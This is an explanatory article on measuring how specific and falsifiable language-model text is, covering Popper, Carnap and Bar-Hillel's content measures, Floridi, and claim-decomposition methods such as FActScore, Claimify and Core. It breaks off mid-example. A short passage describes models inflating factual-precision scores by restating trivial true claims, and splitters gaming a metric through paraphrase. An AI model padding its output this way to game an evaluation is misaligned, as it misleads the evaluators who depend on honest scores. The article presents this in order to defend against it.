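# Scoring how specific and falsifiable generated text is, claim by claim

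## What it means for a claim to rule something out

Claim-by-claim scoring measures how much a piece of writing asserts. An evaluator splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each stand alone and express one thing that could be true or false, and rates each claim on how much it rules out, whether anyone could check it, and how concrete it is. The method is particularly useful for evaluating language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because their output can be fluent and accurate but still assert almost nothing. Its ideas come mostly from the philosophy of science of the 1930s and from an attempt in the early 1950s to measure the content of a sentence numerically.

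A writer can reach perfect accuracy by avoiding claims that could easily be wrong. Suppose one weather forecaster says every morning that the temperature will stay between −40 and +50 degrees, and is right every day of a long career. Another predicts the day's high to within two degrees and is right four days in five. The first forecaster scores higher on accuracy, although nobody could use those forecasts to plan a day outdoors. Factual precision, the share of a text's atomic claims that a trusted source supports, has the same weakness, because a writer can raise it by adding trivial claims. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962) called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail.

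### Specificity, falsifiability, checkability and concreteness

A claim's specificity is the share or number of possibilities it rules out, out of those open before the claim was made. Those open possibilities are the claim's reference class, and the score depends on them. For example, "The thief is left-handed" rules out most people if the reference class is everyone in the city, but nobody if the police have already narrowed the search to left-handed suspects.

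A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. It is checkable if someone with available means could find out whether it is true. It is concrete to the extent that it refers to particular things, actions, times and amounts that a person could perceive. These are separate qualities, though they are easily treated as one, roughly "not being vague". Four short sentences are enough to show how they differ.

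| Sentence | Specificity | Falsifiable? | Checkability | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar sneezed exactly three times on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. | High | Yes | None today | High |
| Paris has more than ten inhabitants. | Almost none | Yes | Very easy | Fairly high |
| The red ball on the kitchen table will roll off by noon or it will not. | None | No | Nothing to find out | High |
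| Energy is conserved in every process. | High | Yes | Testable case by case | Low |

Whether a claim is falsifiable depends only on what it excludes, but whether anyone can check it changes as records disappear and instruments improve. A claim about how many times Caesar sneezed is falsifiable because a bystander could have counted, even though no one can check it now. Popper made a similar distinction about the early tests of Einstein's theory of gravitation. With the instruments of the time, no one could settle the result with complete assurance, but a refutation was clearly possible.

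Sentences like the one about Paris inflate accuracy scores because they are easy to confirm and rule out almost nothing a reader might have believed. The ball sentence is a vacuous claim, meaning that it holds whatever the facts are. It would still score well on concreteness alone, because a red ball, a kitchen table and noon are easy to picture. The sentence about energy describes nothing a person can picture, but it rules out every perpetual motion machine.

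### Popper's degrees of falsifiability

Popper arrived at his view by asking what was wrong with certain theories that always seemed to fit. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, he describes a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation. A follower of Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove to himself that he dared to do it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain, and he came to see this as their main weakness, though admirers considered it a strength.

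Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, so that the stars would seem slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no such shift, the result would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded from this contrast that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is."

Popper had already stated the rule more exactly in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* dates the German original to 1935). A statement's potential falsifiers are the reports of single observable facts that would contradict it. Popper called the class of these falsifiers the statement's empirical content, so a reader learns more about the world from a statement that has more of them.

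Popper compared how falsifiable two statements are by checking whether the potential falsifiers of one include those of the other. A statement x is more falsifiable than a statement y if everything that would falsify y would also falsify x, and some further observations would falsify x alone. If exactly the same observations would falsify both, they are equally falsifiable. If each has falsifiers that the other lacks, their degrees of falsifiability are not comparable. Counting falsifiers would not work, because every empirical theory has infinitely many and the infinities are all the same size. Joining a forbidden event to any other event gives another forbidden event.

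Popper compares four statements about bodies that move in closed orbits. The one that rules out the most is "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles". Restricting it to planets makes it less universal, and replacing "circles" with "ellipses" makes it less precise, since a circle is a special case of an ellipse. Either change removes potential falsifiers. Making both gives "all orbits of planets are ellipses", which follows from each of the other three statements. But "all orbits of planets are circles" and "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses" can't be ranked against each other, because a planet on a stretched ellipse would refute only the first and a comet on an egg-shaped path would refute only the second.

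Giving every claim a number puts all pairs of claims in order, including the pairs that logic leaves unordered. Popper thought that any such attempt "must contain an arbitrary, extra-logical element". For example, whether "all adult men are more than two feet high" forbids more than "all adult men are less than nine feet high" depends on how one chooses to divide up the scale of heights. Popper did allow numbers at the two ends. A tautology such as "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" gets 0, a self-contradiction gets 1, and every empirical statement lies strictly between them. He also noted that the more a statement forbids, the more falsifiable it is and the lower its logical probability.

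### Two measures of content

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made that inverse relation calculable, first in a technical report, *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952), and then in a philosophy journal article, *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953). Their measures apply to sentences of a small artificial language. Someone has to choose that language and the weight of each possibility before calculating anything, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel openly accepted that these choices have an arbitrary element.

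Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be in one of four conditions, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete descriptions of the community. The content of a sentence is what it excludes from those 64. If p(h) is the total weight of the possibilities in which a sentence h is true, the two measures are:

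cont(h) = 1 − p(h)

inf(h) = −log₂ p(h)

The measure cont is the share of possibilities that the sentence rules out. The measure inf is in bits, where one bit corresponds to cutting the possibilities in half. With equal weight on all 64 descriptions, the census gives values such as these:

| Sentence | Possibilities left | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or not male | 64 | 0 | 0 |
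| At least one of the three is old | 56 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| a is female | 32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
| A full description of all three | 1 | 0.98 | 6 |

The formulas carry over to ordinary sentences once someone supplies a probability. Take two forecasts for a fairly wet town:

- "It will rain this month", with p = 0.95. Here cont = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and inf = −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits.
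- "It will rain on Tuesday afternoon", with p = 0.10. Here cont = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and inf = −log₂ 0.10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

Popper's method also ranks a forecast of rain on a particular Tuesday as more falsifiable than a forecast of rain at some point that month, without using any numbers. A completely dry month would refute both forecasts, but a month with rain on every day except that Tuesday would refute only the Tuesday forecast.

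The two measures rank the forecasts in the same order but differ on how far apart they are. The Tuesday forecast has 18 times the content of the monthly one by cont, and about 45 times by inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because they found that their intuitions about adding up content were inconsistent. Suppose a receiver learns one independent yes-or-no fact after another. The first adds 1/2 to cont, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, although the later facts are no less useful. Each adds exactly one bit to inf. If the forecaster adds an independent prediction that also has a probability of 0.10, cont rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, while inf doubles from 3.32 to 6.64.

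This seems to favour inf for a text made of many claims, at least for computing a total, and the total has a sensible interpretation. About 45 independent claims as safe as "it will rain this month" add up to the 3.32 bits of the Tuesday forecast, and the chance that all 45 are true is also about 0.10. A long list of near-certainties therefore carries some risk of error, though very little per claim.

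With inf, however, two sentences together can have more content than the sum of their separate contents, which never happens with cont. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined an object that might be any one of 64 kinds. One sentence narrows it to 32 kinds, and another narrows it to a different 32, with only one kind in both sets. Each sentence carries one bit. Together they identify the object's kind and carry six bits, so scoring the claims separately and adding the scores would miss four bits.

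In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, p is a logical probability, fixed by the language before anyone looks at the world. Every simple sentence gets 1/2, so "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon" would have the same content in a desert as in a rainforest. The figures of 0.95 and 0.10 depend on knowledge of the local climate, so they belong to what Carnap and Bar-Hillel call relative information, the content a sentence adds to what the receiver already knows. For inf, the relative measure has the same form, −log₂ of the sentence's probability given that knowledge. It also accounts for redundancy, since a reader who has already accepted the Tuesday forecast learns nothing from the monthly one, while a reader who has accepted only the monthly forecast still gains about 3.25 bits from the Tuesday one.

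### Why a contradiction gets the top score

A contradiction is true in no possible state, so p = 0, cont = 1 and inf is infinite. *On Quantifying Semantic Information* shows how strange these values are compared with ordinary ones. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible states, and a complete and correct description of the actual state has a cont of 0.875 and an inf of 3. A sentence that both asserts and denies one of the facts scores higher on both measures, with a cont of 1 and an infinite inf.

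Carnap and Bar-Hillel recognized and defended this result. Their notion of information does not require truth, so a false sentence can be highly informative, and a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) doubts that many readers are satisfied with that answer.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that a contradiction asserts too much to be useful, because any conclusion follows from it. A consistent statement divides all other statements into those it contradicts and those it allows, which a contradiction can't do. Popper therefore required a statement to be consistent before it could count as falsifiable. On his scale, a contradiction scores 1, the maximum, and an empirical statement must score less than 1.

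In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi named the problem the "Bar-Hillel-Carnap Paradox". On the older theory, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon", and Floridi took this as a sign that the theory was fundamentally wrong. Earlier authors had proposed local fixes, such as leaving contradictions out of the calculation or assigning them zero content. Floridi instead proposed that only true statements should count as information, and measured how far a statement is from the actual situation.

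The distance, written ϑ, runs from −1 to +1. A true statement that fits the situation exactly has a distance of 0. A true but loose statement has a positive distance equal to the share of all possible situations compatible with it, so a tautology has a distance of +1. A false statement has a negative distance, which reaches −1 for a contradiction. For a message that lists simple claims, the size of this negative distance is the share of those claims that are false. The degree of informativeness is 1 − ϑ², so tautologies and contradictions both score zero. In Floridi's example, there are nine people in a library. "There is someone in the library" and "there are 9 or 10 people in the library" are both true, but the first is much further from the facts. "There are ten people" and "there are fifty people" are both false, but the first is much closer to the facts.

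In a model with 64 possible situations, Floridi's formula gives a true statement compatible with 63 of them an informativeness of only 0.03. A full description with one error in six facts gets 0.97. This seems about right, since most people would rather have the nearly correct description. The formula is less convincing for a consistent description that is wrong on all six facts. That description gets a distance of −1 and an informativeness of zero, the same as a contradiction, although Floridi's own conditions reserve −1 for contradictions.

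Others have objected to Floridi's theory more broadly. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) concludes that the theory fails to achieve its aim, and proposes a different measure, based on the unit circle, that also gives contradictions and tautologies zero. In *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, Thomas Macaulay Ferguson constructs a pair of self-referring statements that any theory of Floridi's type must class as both conveying and not conveying information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory handles these statements without inconsistency. Other writers, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measure information by closeness to the whole truth, which lets a false statement carry information.

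Floridi's measure has more practical problems when used to score a text. An evaluator has to know the actual situation before calculating anything, and the result mixes accuracy with specificity, when the reason for measuring specificity was to see what accuracy leaves out. The encyclopedia gives an example of why the two should be scored separately. If a caterer will have exactly 200 guests, "there will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more informative and more useful to a cook. Separate scores can record that it is both false and informative. On this view, Popper's reply is enough, and an evaluator can test for consistency first and measure content only among the statements that pass. The test has to cover the whole text, because "Tuesday will be dry" and "Tuesday will be wet" each look specific when scored alone.

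### Claims that something exists somewhere

The other awkward case is the bare existence claim, such as Popper's "There are white ravens." One white raven would confirm it, but no observation could refute it, because no one can search all of space and time. Conversely, one white raven would refute the universal claim "All ravens are black", but no number of black ravens could establish it.

Specificity and falsifiability differ for pure existence claims such as "There are white ravens." This claim excludes every possible world without white ravens, so a measure that counts possibilities gives it some content. But it excludes no observation, so it has no empirical content in Popper's sense. Popper explicitly noted that adding a pure existence claim to a theory can increase the theory's logical content, meaning everything that follows from it, without changing its empirical content.

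Popper accepted the consequence and classed isolated existence claims as non-empirical, along with metaphysics. But he insisted that falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", and he thought that unfalsifiable ideas had often grown into testable science. One objection is that scientists often make existence claims. Chemists, for instance, inferred from the periodic table that element 72 should exist. Popper replied that the bare claim had been little help in finding it. Every search failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of the element's properties, and chemists then found hafnium. An existence claim by itself forbids no possible observation, but it can add to the testable content of a theory that includes it.

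Popper's argument applies to existence claims with no boundary in space or time. An existence claim with a boundary can be refuted. For example, a census taker can refute "at least one of the three is old" by visiting the three people. A reader who searches for a week and finds nothing has not refuted "there is a study showing that coffee prevents gout". If the writer names the journal and the year, the reader could show that the claim is false by checking that year's issues.

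## Splitting the text into atomic claims

Measures such as cont and inf apply to one statement at a time, so an evaluator has to break a text into atomic claims before scoring it. Researchers call this step decomposition, and they usually have a language model do it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the public library in a town called Larkfield and gets this answer: "Great question! The library opened in 1912. It moved to Mill Street in 1987 because the old building had flooded." The evaluator goes through five steps:

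1. Select the sentences that assert something. "Great question!" is a non-claim, a stretch of text that asserts nothing, so the evaluator sets it aside.
2. Resolve ambiguity. "It" refers to the library.
3. Split each sentence. The last one contains three claims: the library moved to Mill Street in 1987, the old building had flooded, and the flood was the reason for the move.
4. Decontextualize, which means rewriting each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "The library" becomes "the Larkfield public library".
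5. Check the claims against the source. Each one has to follow from the text, and together they have to cover everything in it.

Most existing methods come from fact-checking, and their selection step drops whatever nobody could verify. For example, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese-language answers into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and split only the 2,484 facts. This step needs to change when measuring specificity, because otherwise an answer with two precise sentences and twenty vague opinions would score the same as the two precise sentences alone. The evaluator should keep opinions, instructions and loose generalizations, set aside only text that makes no claim, and record how much of the answer that text takes up.

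### How small a claim should be

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized decomposition as a way to measure factual precision. A program splits a passage into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into "independent facts", guided by seven fixed examples and an eighth that the program picks for its similarity to the sentence. A model then checks each claim against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues applied the method to biographies that 12 language models each wrote of 500 people.

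Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, pointed out that FActScore lowers a text's score for mistakes that may have come from the splitter rather than the writer. They kept the biographies and most of the procedure, but split the 21 worked examples again by hand. They followed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact gives one property of an individual or one relation between individuals. They combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, an approach in linguistics that also treats events as individuals. The sentence "Ada sold the boat to Tom in May" then describes a sale with a seller, an object, a buyer and a date, each of which can be a separate claim.

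To compare splitters, Wanner and colleagues counted the claims per biography that the original sentences supported, a measure they call DecompScore. The Russellian/Neo-Davidsonian prompt produced 42.3 supported claims per biography, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's prompt and 20.0 for the coarsest method. A prompt with FActScore's examples but a differently worded instruction produced 32.1, so the worked examples seem to determine the size of the claims much more than the instruction does.

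It is unclear whether smaller claims are better. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Over-splitting produces claims that rule out almost nothing, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Each such claim lowers the text's average specificity, although the text has not changed. A reasonable rule is to stop when the next split would only produce something every reader already accepts, or would break a connection the author made.

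### Adding context without adding content

A claim taken out of its sentence often can't stand alone. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) found in *DNDSCORE* that adding the missing context can undo part of the splitting. In their example, a generated biography places the film director Quentin Tarantino in 1930s cinema. The sentence splits into three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. But when a model rewrites the claims to stand alone, it adds the 1930s to each one, which makes all three false.

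DnDScore keeps two versions of each claim, a short one and one with context. The checking model sees both but must judge only the short one. This keeps an error in the added context from making a true claim fail. In one case, the model gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of a different wrestler. The version with context, which said he had begun a wrestling career, then failed the ordinary check, while the short version passed under DnDScore.

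Claimify, a method from Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research, puts square brackets around words it infers from context. If the text answers a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets are useful for scoring specificity because they show which words were not in the original sentence.

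### Selection and ambiguity in Claimify

Claimify has a separate stage for each of the first two steps. In the selection stage, a model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites it to keep only that part. In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows several readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both advances happened at both companies, or that one happened at each. The model resolves the ambiguity only if readers would probably agree on the answer, given the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences this way, depending on the model.

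Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They first measured how many of the extracted claims were entailed by the source, meaning that they must be true if the source is true. The share was 99.0% for Claimify and about the same for VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. It was 89.1% for DnD, the prompt that produces DnDScore's pairs of claims.

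They also measured coverage of each piece of information in the source. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a poor splitter might extract "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". The source entails this claim, but the claim omits the two numbers, which carried most of the content. Claimify correctly included verifiable pieces and left out the rest in 87.9% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the next best method. It still missed about one verifiable piece in eight.

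The selection stage contributed most to Claimify's combined coverage score (macro F1, which gives equal weight to verifiable and unverifiable pieces). Removing selection lowered the score from 83.7% to 54.4%, while removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9%. Methods score higher on this measure when they leave out opinions, so these results don't show how well Claimify would work with the broader selection rule that specificity requires.

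### Checking the split automatically

DecompScore has a loophole, as Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, noted: a splitter can raise its score by paraphrasing the same true claim again and again. DecMetrics therefore combines three measures, each of which relies on a small model trained to judge whether one statement supports another:

- Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text.
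- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program puts two claims in the same cluster if either supports the other, and then computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C.

With natural logarithms, four claims on four different points have an entropy of 1.39. If two of the four overlap, the entropy falls to 1.04, and four paraphrases of one claim have an entropy of 0. A splitter that returns the original sentence unchanged gets full marks for completeness and correctness, but its entropy is 0. Entropy alone is just as misleading. In Huang's comparison, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, at 2.62, but the source supported only 10.8% of its claims.

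Huang trained the judging model on claims from 180 Wikipedia summaries. It was right 99.1% of the time on held-out examples of the same kind, compared with 94.3% for the best existing model. On MultiNLI, a general test of the same skill, it scored 72.0%, while several existing models exceeded 90%. An evaluator should check its judgments by hand before using it on essays or advice.

The quality of a split also varies with the kind of text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims from biographies and other factual answers, in which all but one were faithful to the source, 96.8% could stand alone, and only three claims were missing. In a study of software requirements, *ReqGenX* (2026), automatic scoring put most unsupported rates below 3%, but the claims covered only 75.6% to 87.2% of one document set. Medical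 advice was even harder to split. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled the claims from three chatbot answers and found that only 14 of the 75 claims from FActScore's prompt were valid. Their own prompt, written for medical answers, produced 39 claims, 28 of them valid. The sample is small, but the errors, such as missing conditions and commands treated as facts, are of kinds that seldom arise in biographies.

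### How far scores move when only the claims change

Several of these studies scored the same texts repeatedly with different sets of claims. The percentages below are factual precision.

| Texts | What changed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 biographies | Splitting method (six compared) | 24.1% | 35.3% |
| The same biographies | Context added to the same claims | 33.0% | 46.0% |
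| 300 medical answers | Splitting method (three compared) | 32% | 82% |

PredPatt has the lowest score in the first row. It is an older method that works from a sentence's grammar, and it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil". The other five methods are within 2.3 percentage points of each other on average. However, a poor splitter can change the ranking of the writers. GPT-4's biographies scored higher than ChatGPT's with FActScore's prompt (55.9% to 52.2%), but lower with PredPatt (35.6% to 36.8%).

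In the second row, the number of claims stayed the same, and much of the rise came from replacing pronouns with names so the checker could identify who "she" referred to. Changing the order of the steps and using DnDScore's paired check raised the average as high as 61.5%. GPT-4o was the checker for the medical scores, and each method's average leaves out answers from which the method extracted no claims. VeriScore, which had the highest score, extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers.

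These are accuracy scores, but specificity scores depend on the same claims. An evaluator comparing two texts should split both with the same model, prompt and examples, and report all three.

### Errors that change how specific a text looks

A splitter can make a vague sentence more definite without flagging the change. If "Coffee may help some people concentrate" becomes "Coffee helps people concentrate", the new claim rules out more than the original. Some prompts encourage this. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) includes a rule to leave out hedges unless they assert something themselves, which suits fact-checking but not measuring vagueness. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) protects better against such changes because it forbids added information and discourages words not in the source.

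An evaluator can detect sharpening by checking whether the source entails each claim. A source that entails a claim excludes every possibility the claim excludes, so the claim can't be more specific than the source. The coffee claim fails this test because coffee might help only a few people. The opposite error, making a precise sentence vaguer, passes the entailment test but shows up in coverage, as with the "numerous" stars and stripes. An evaluator can also search the source for words such as "may", "some" and "often" and check that the claims keep each one.

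Added context is harder to catch, because the text usually entails the longer claim. "He was a director" rules out far less than "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and if three claims all repeat the 1930s, an evaluator who adds up their specificity counts the date three times. The problem usually shows up as a phrase repeated across claims from one sentence. The evaluator can avoid it by using the bracketed words to identify the subject and scoring only what the rest of the claim adds, as with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative information.

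Splitting a sentence can also remove a logical connection between its parts, which changes how much it rules out. For example, "The bakery delivers on Sunday unless it snows" excludes only one of the four combinations of snow and delivery, a Sunday with no snow and no delivery. If the combinations are weighted equally, its cont is 0.25. "The bakery delivers on Sunday" excludes two combinations, so dropping the condition doubles the cont to 0.50 and makes the bakery's promise look firmer than it is.

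If a splitter reduces "The shop closed because the rent rose" to two separate events, it loses the claim that one caused the other. That claim may be the only new information for a reader who already knows about both events. It also rules out other explanations, such as the shop closing only because the owner was retiring.

A connection has been lost when a linking word in the source has no counterpart in the claims, or when a claim presents a condition as a fact. In one answer from the MedScore study, doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. Splitting this with FActScore's prompt produced "The tests are rare", which was only a condition in the answer, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition.

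Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) deal with this in *TriQua* by attaching times, causes, conditions and exceptions to a core claim as labelled qualifiers. They compared TriQua with RefChecker, which reduces each claim to a subject, relation and object. On biographies, a language model judged that the source entailed more than 99% of the claims from either method. On longer answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, it judged that the source entailed 92.9% of RefChecker's claims and 98.5% of TriQua's. A second judge model found a similar gap.

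When measuring accuracy, TriQua counts each qualifier as a separate unit, so that one wrong date does not make the whole claim count as wrong. For specificity, scoring the claim and its qualifiers together is better. An exception weakens a claim, so counting it as an extra unit would credit the text for content that the exception removes.

### Can claims capture an argument?

One objection to splitting is that an argument's depth lies in the relations between its claims, so splitting destroys what is worth measuring. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, provide strong evidence for this. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a false order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy before she leaves him and goes out with John. In the altered version,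 each event is still true, but Amy goes out with John first, which makes her seem partly to blame for the violence.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether existing methods gave the honest summaries higher scores than the altered ones. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.45, and a model that judged each summary as a whole got only 64.23. Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

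DoveScore's improvement suggests a partial answer to the objection, which is that the evaluator can record a stated connection as a claim of its own. "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John" and "the rent rise caused the closure" both rule something out, and someone could check them like any other claim. Recording these connections recovers much of the information that a careless split loses.

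Splitting a text into claims loses some information about the whole, even if the stated connections are scored too. Whether ten steps justify a conclusion depends on all of them together. Claims can also carry more information together than they do separately, as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example of the 64 kinds of object. High claim-by-claim scores are therefore weak evidence that an argument is deep. Very low scores are more informative. If every claim in a text is vacuous, including every stated connection, the whole text rules out nothing, because joining statements that are true in every possible case gives another statement that is true in every possible case.

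### Rules for difficult sentences

Hedges, conditions, value judgments, metaphors and instructions cause most of the problems in splitting text into atomic claims. An evaluator should decide in advance how to treat them and include examples of them in the prompt.

| Kind of sentence | Original | Claim to record | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Green tea may help some people sleep. | Green tea may help some people sleep. | Green tea helps people sleep. |
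| Conditional | If the pipe freezes, it will burst. | If the pipe freezes, it will burst. | The pipe will burst. |
| Value judgment | The beautiful old station opened in 1890. | The station opened in 1890. The station is beautiful (value judgment). | Architects admire the station. |
| Metaphor | The new tax is a noose around small firms. | The new tax makes it harder for small firms to survive. | The new tax will bankrupt most small firms. |
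| Instruction | Salt the water before you add the pasta. | Salting the water before adding the pasta [makes the pasta taste better]. | The writer mentions salting the water. |

The rule for hedges matches the TriQua prompt, which keeps negations and words such as "can" and "may" inside the claim. A conditional stays whole because the author only supposes the "if" part, such as "the pipe freezes".

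For value judgments, Liu and colleagues keep any factual core and drop the author's own opinion. If the text attributes an opinion to someone else, they keep it as a fact about who holds it. This is sensible for fact-checking, but it can discard testable claims. In one of their worked examples, a passage describes a city plan as a "recipe for disaster" that will probably destroy local businesses, and the correct output is an empty list. The prediction about businesses is vague, but a later survey of the city centre could provide evidence against it. An evaluator measuring specificity should keep the prediction, and should also keep the value judgment with a label, so that an essay full of unsupported praise is still scored.

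The splitter may invent a precise meaning for a metaphor. To avoid this, the evaluator applies Claimify's test for ambiguity. If most readers would agree on a literal meaning, the evaluator writes the weakest literal version that fits. Otherwise, the metaphor is a non-claim.

An instruction is neither true nor false, but it implies a claim about why someone should follow it. Huang and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt handled advice badly. From a forum reply about losing weight quickly, it extracted "Starving yourself is mentioned as an option", which describes the reply and would be true whatever the medical facts were. The MedScore prompt extracted "Starving oneself is not considered a healthy method for weight loss", which medical evidence could contradict. The implied claim should name an outcome that the surrounding text supports, in brackets if the author did not state it.

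### A worked example

These three sentences of career advice need most of the rules:

> Success in a new job comes from balancing confidence with humility. Strong relationships can often make a difference. Ask your manager in the first week which two results matter most by day 90.

All three sentences pass the selection step. The first two are vague but still assert something. The third is an instruction, so Zhang and colleagues would leave it unsplit, and Liu and colleagues' prompt also excludes pure advice. Either rule would remove the only sentence that contains a date, a number or a definite action.

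The evaluator keeps the first sentence whole because splitting it into "success comes from confidence" and "success comes from humility" would lose the balance between them, which is the author's point. It is unclear, even in context, whether "comes from" means that this balance guarantees success, is necessary for it, or merely helps, so the evaluator keeps the original wording rather than picking a stronger reading.

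In the second sentence, the context makes it reasonably clear that "relationships" means relationships at work and "difference" means a difference to success in the job. The evaluator adds both details in brackets and keeps "can" and "often". Rewriting the sentence as "Good relationships with colleagues improve performance" would remove both hedges and add a direction and an outcome that the author left out.

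The third sentence has no truth value until the evaluator writes out what it implies. The advice is about succeeding in a new job, and day 90 suggests the review that many employers hold after three months. The implied claim is therefore that asking the question leads to a better first review. The complete decomposition has three claims:

| Source sentence | Atomic claim |
|---|---|
| Success in a new job comes from balancing confidence with humility. | Success in a new job comes from balancing confidence with humility. |
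| Strong relationships can often make a difference. | Strong relationships [at work] can often make a difference [to success in a new job]. |
| Ask your manager in the first week which two results matter most by day 90. | Asking one's manager in the first week of a new job which two results matter most by day 90 [leads to a better first review]. |

The final check is for both coverage and entailment. The third claim passes on coverage because it includes the manager, the first week, the two results and day 90. On entailment, everything outside the brackets follows from the passage, but "a better first review" is an inference. Another evaluator might prefer "[helps a new employee succeed]", which is closer to the author's words but much harder to test. The choice will affect the claim's scores, so an evaluator who fills in a definite outcome for one text's instructions has to do the same for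 every text in the comparison.

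## Scoring how much each claim rules out

Both cont and inf need a probability for each claim, but ordinary sentences don't usually state one. An evaluator can ask a model how likely the claim is, given what everyone knows about the topic, or count how many things in a database fit the claim. When neither works, a person or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to rate text on a written scale) can rate the claim directly.

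### Improbability given the obvious

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop language models from inflating their FActScores. They asked ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It replied that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. Such text scores high on factual precision because each restatement counts as another supported claim.

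Their method, Core, starts from a list H of "bleached" claims, which are very likely to be true of anything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes", "X exists" and "X is famous". The weight of a claim c is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's information measure, inf, relative to a reader who already accepts H. A claim that H makes nearly certain therefore has a weight close to zero.

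In practice, Core pairs the claim with one bleached claim at a time and keeps the lowest weight. "X has given interviews" is not very likely given only that X breathes, but it is likely given that X is famous, so it gets a low weight. Core also leaves out any claim that a second model judges to be entailed by a bleached claim.

The probabilities come from a model trained on human judgments that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, collected. Crowdworkers read a premise and used a slider to say how likely a second sentence was. The slider had 10,000 steps, with finer distinctions near 0% and 100%. These are some of their answers for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", with the weight that each probability implies:

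| Second sentence | Judged probability | −log₂ P (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% | 0.07 |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% | 0.25 |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% | 2.84 |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% | 7.38 |

The order seems right. The method's main advantage is that no one had to list the possible situations. It works for any sentence that a model can compare with H, and it accounts for stages being more common than stadiums.

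Core uses the weights to choose which claims to check. It looks for the set with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No claim in the set may entail another, and at least a chosen share of the set must follow from the original text. Suppose a splitter produces four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins:

- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
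- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Collins was a pilot.

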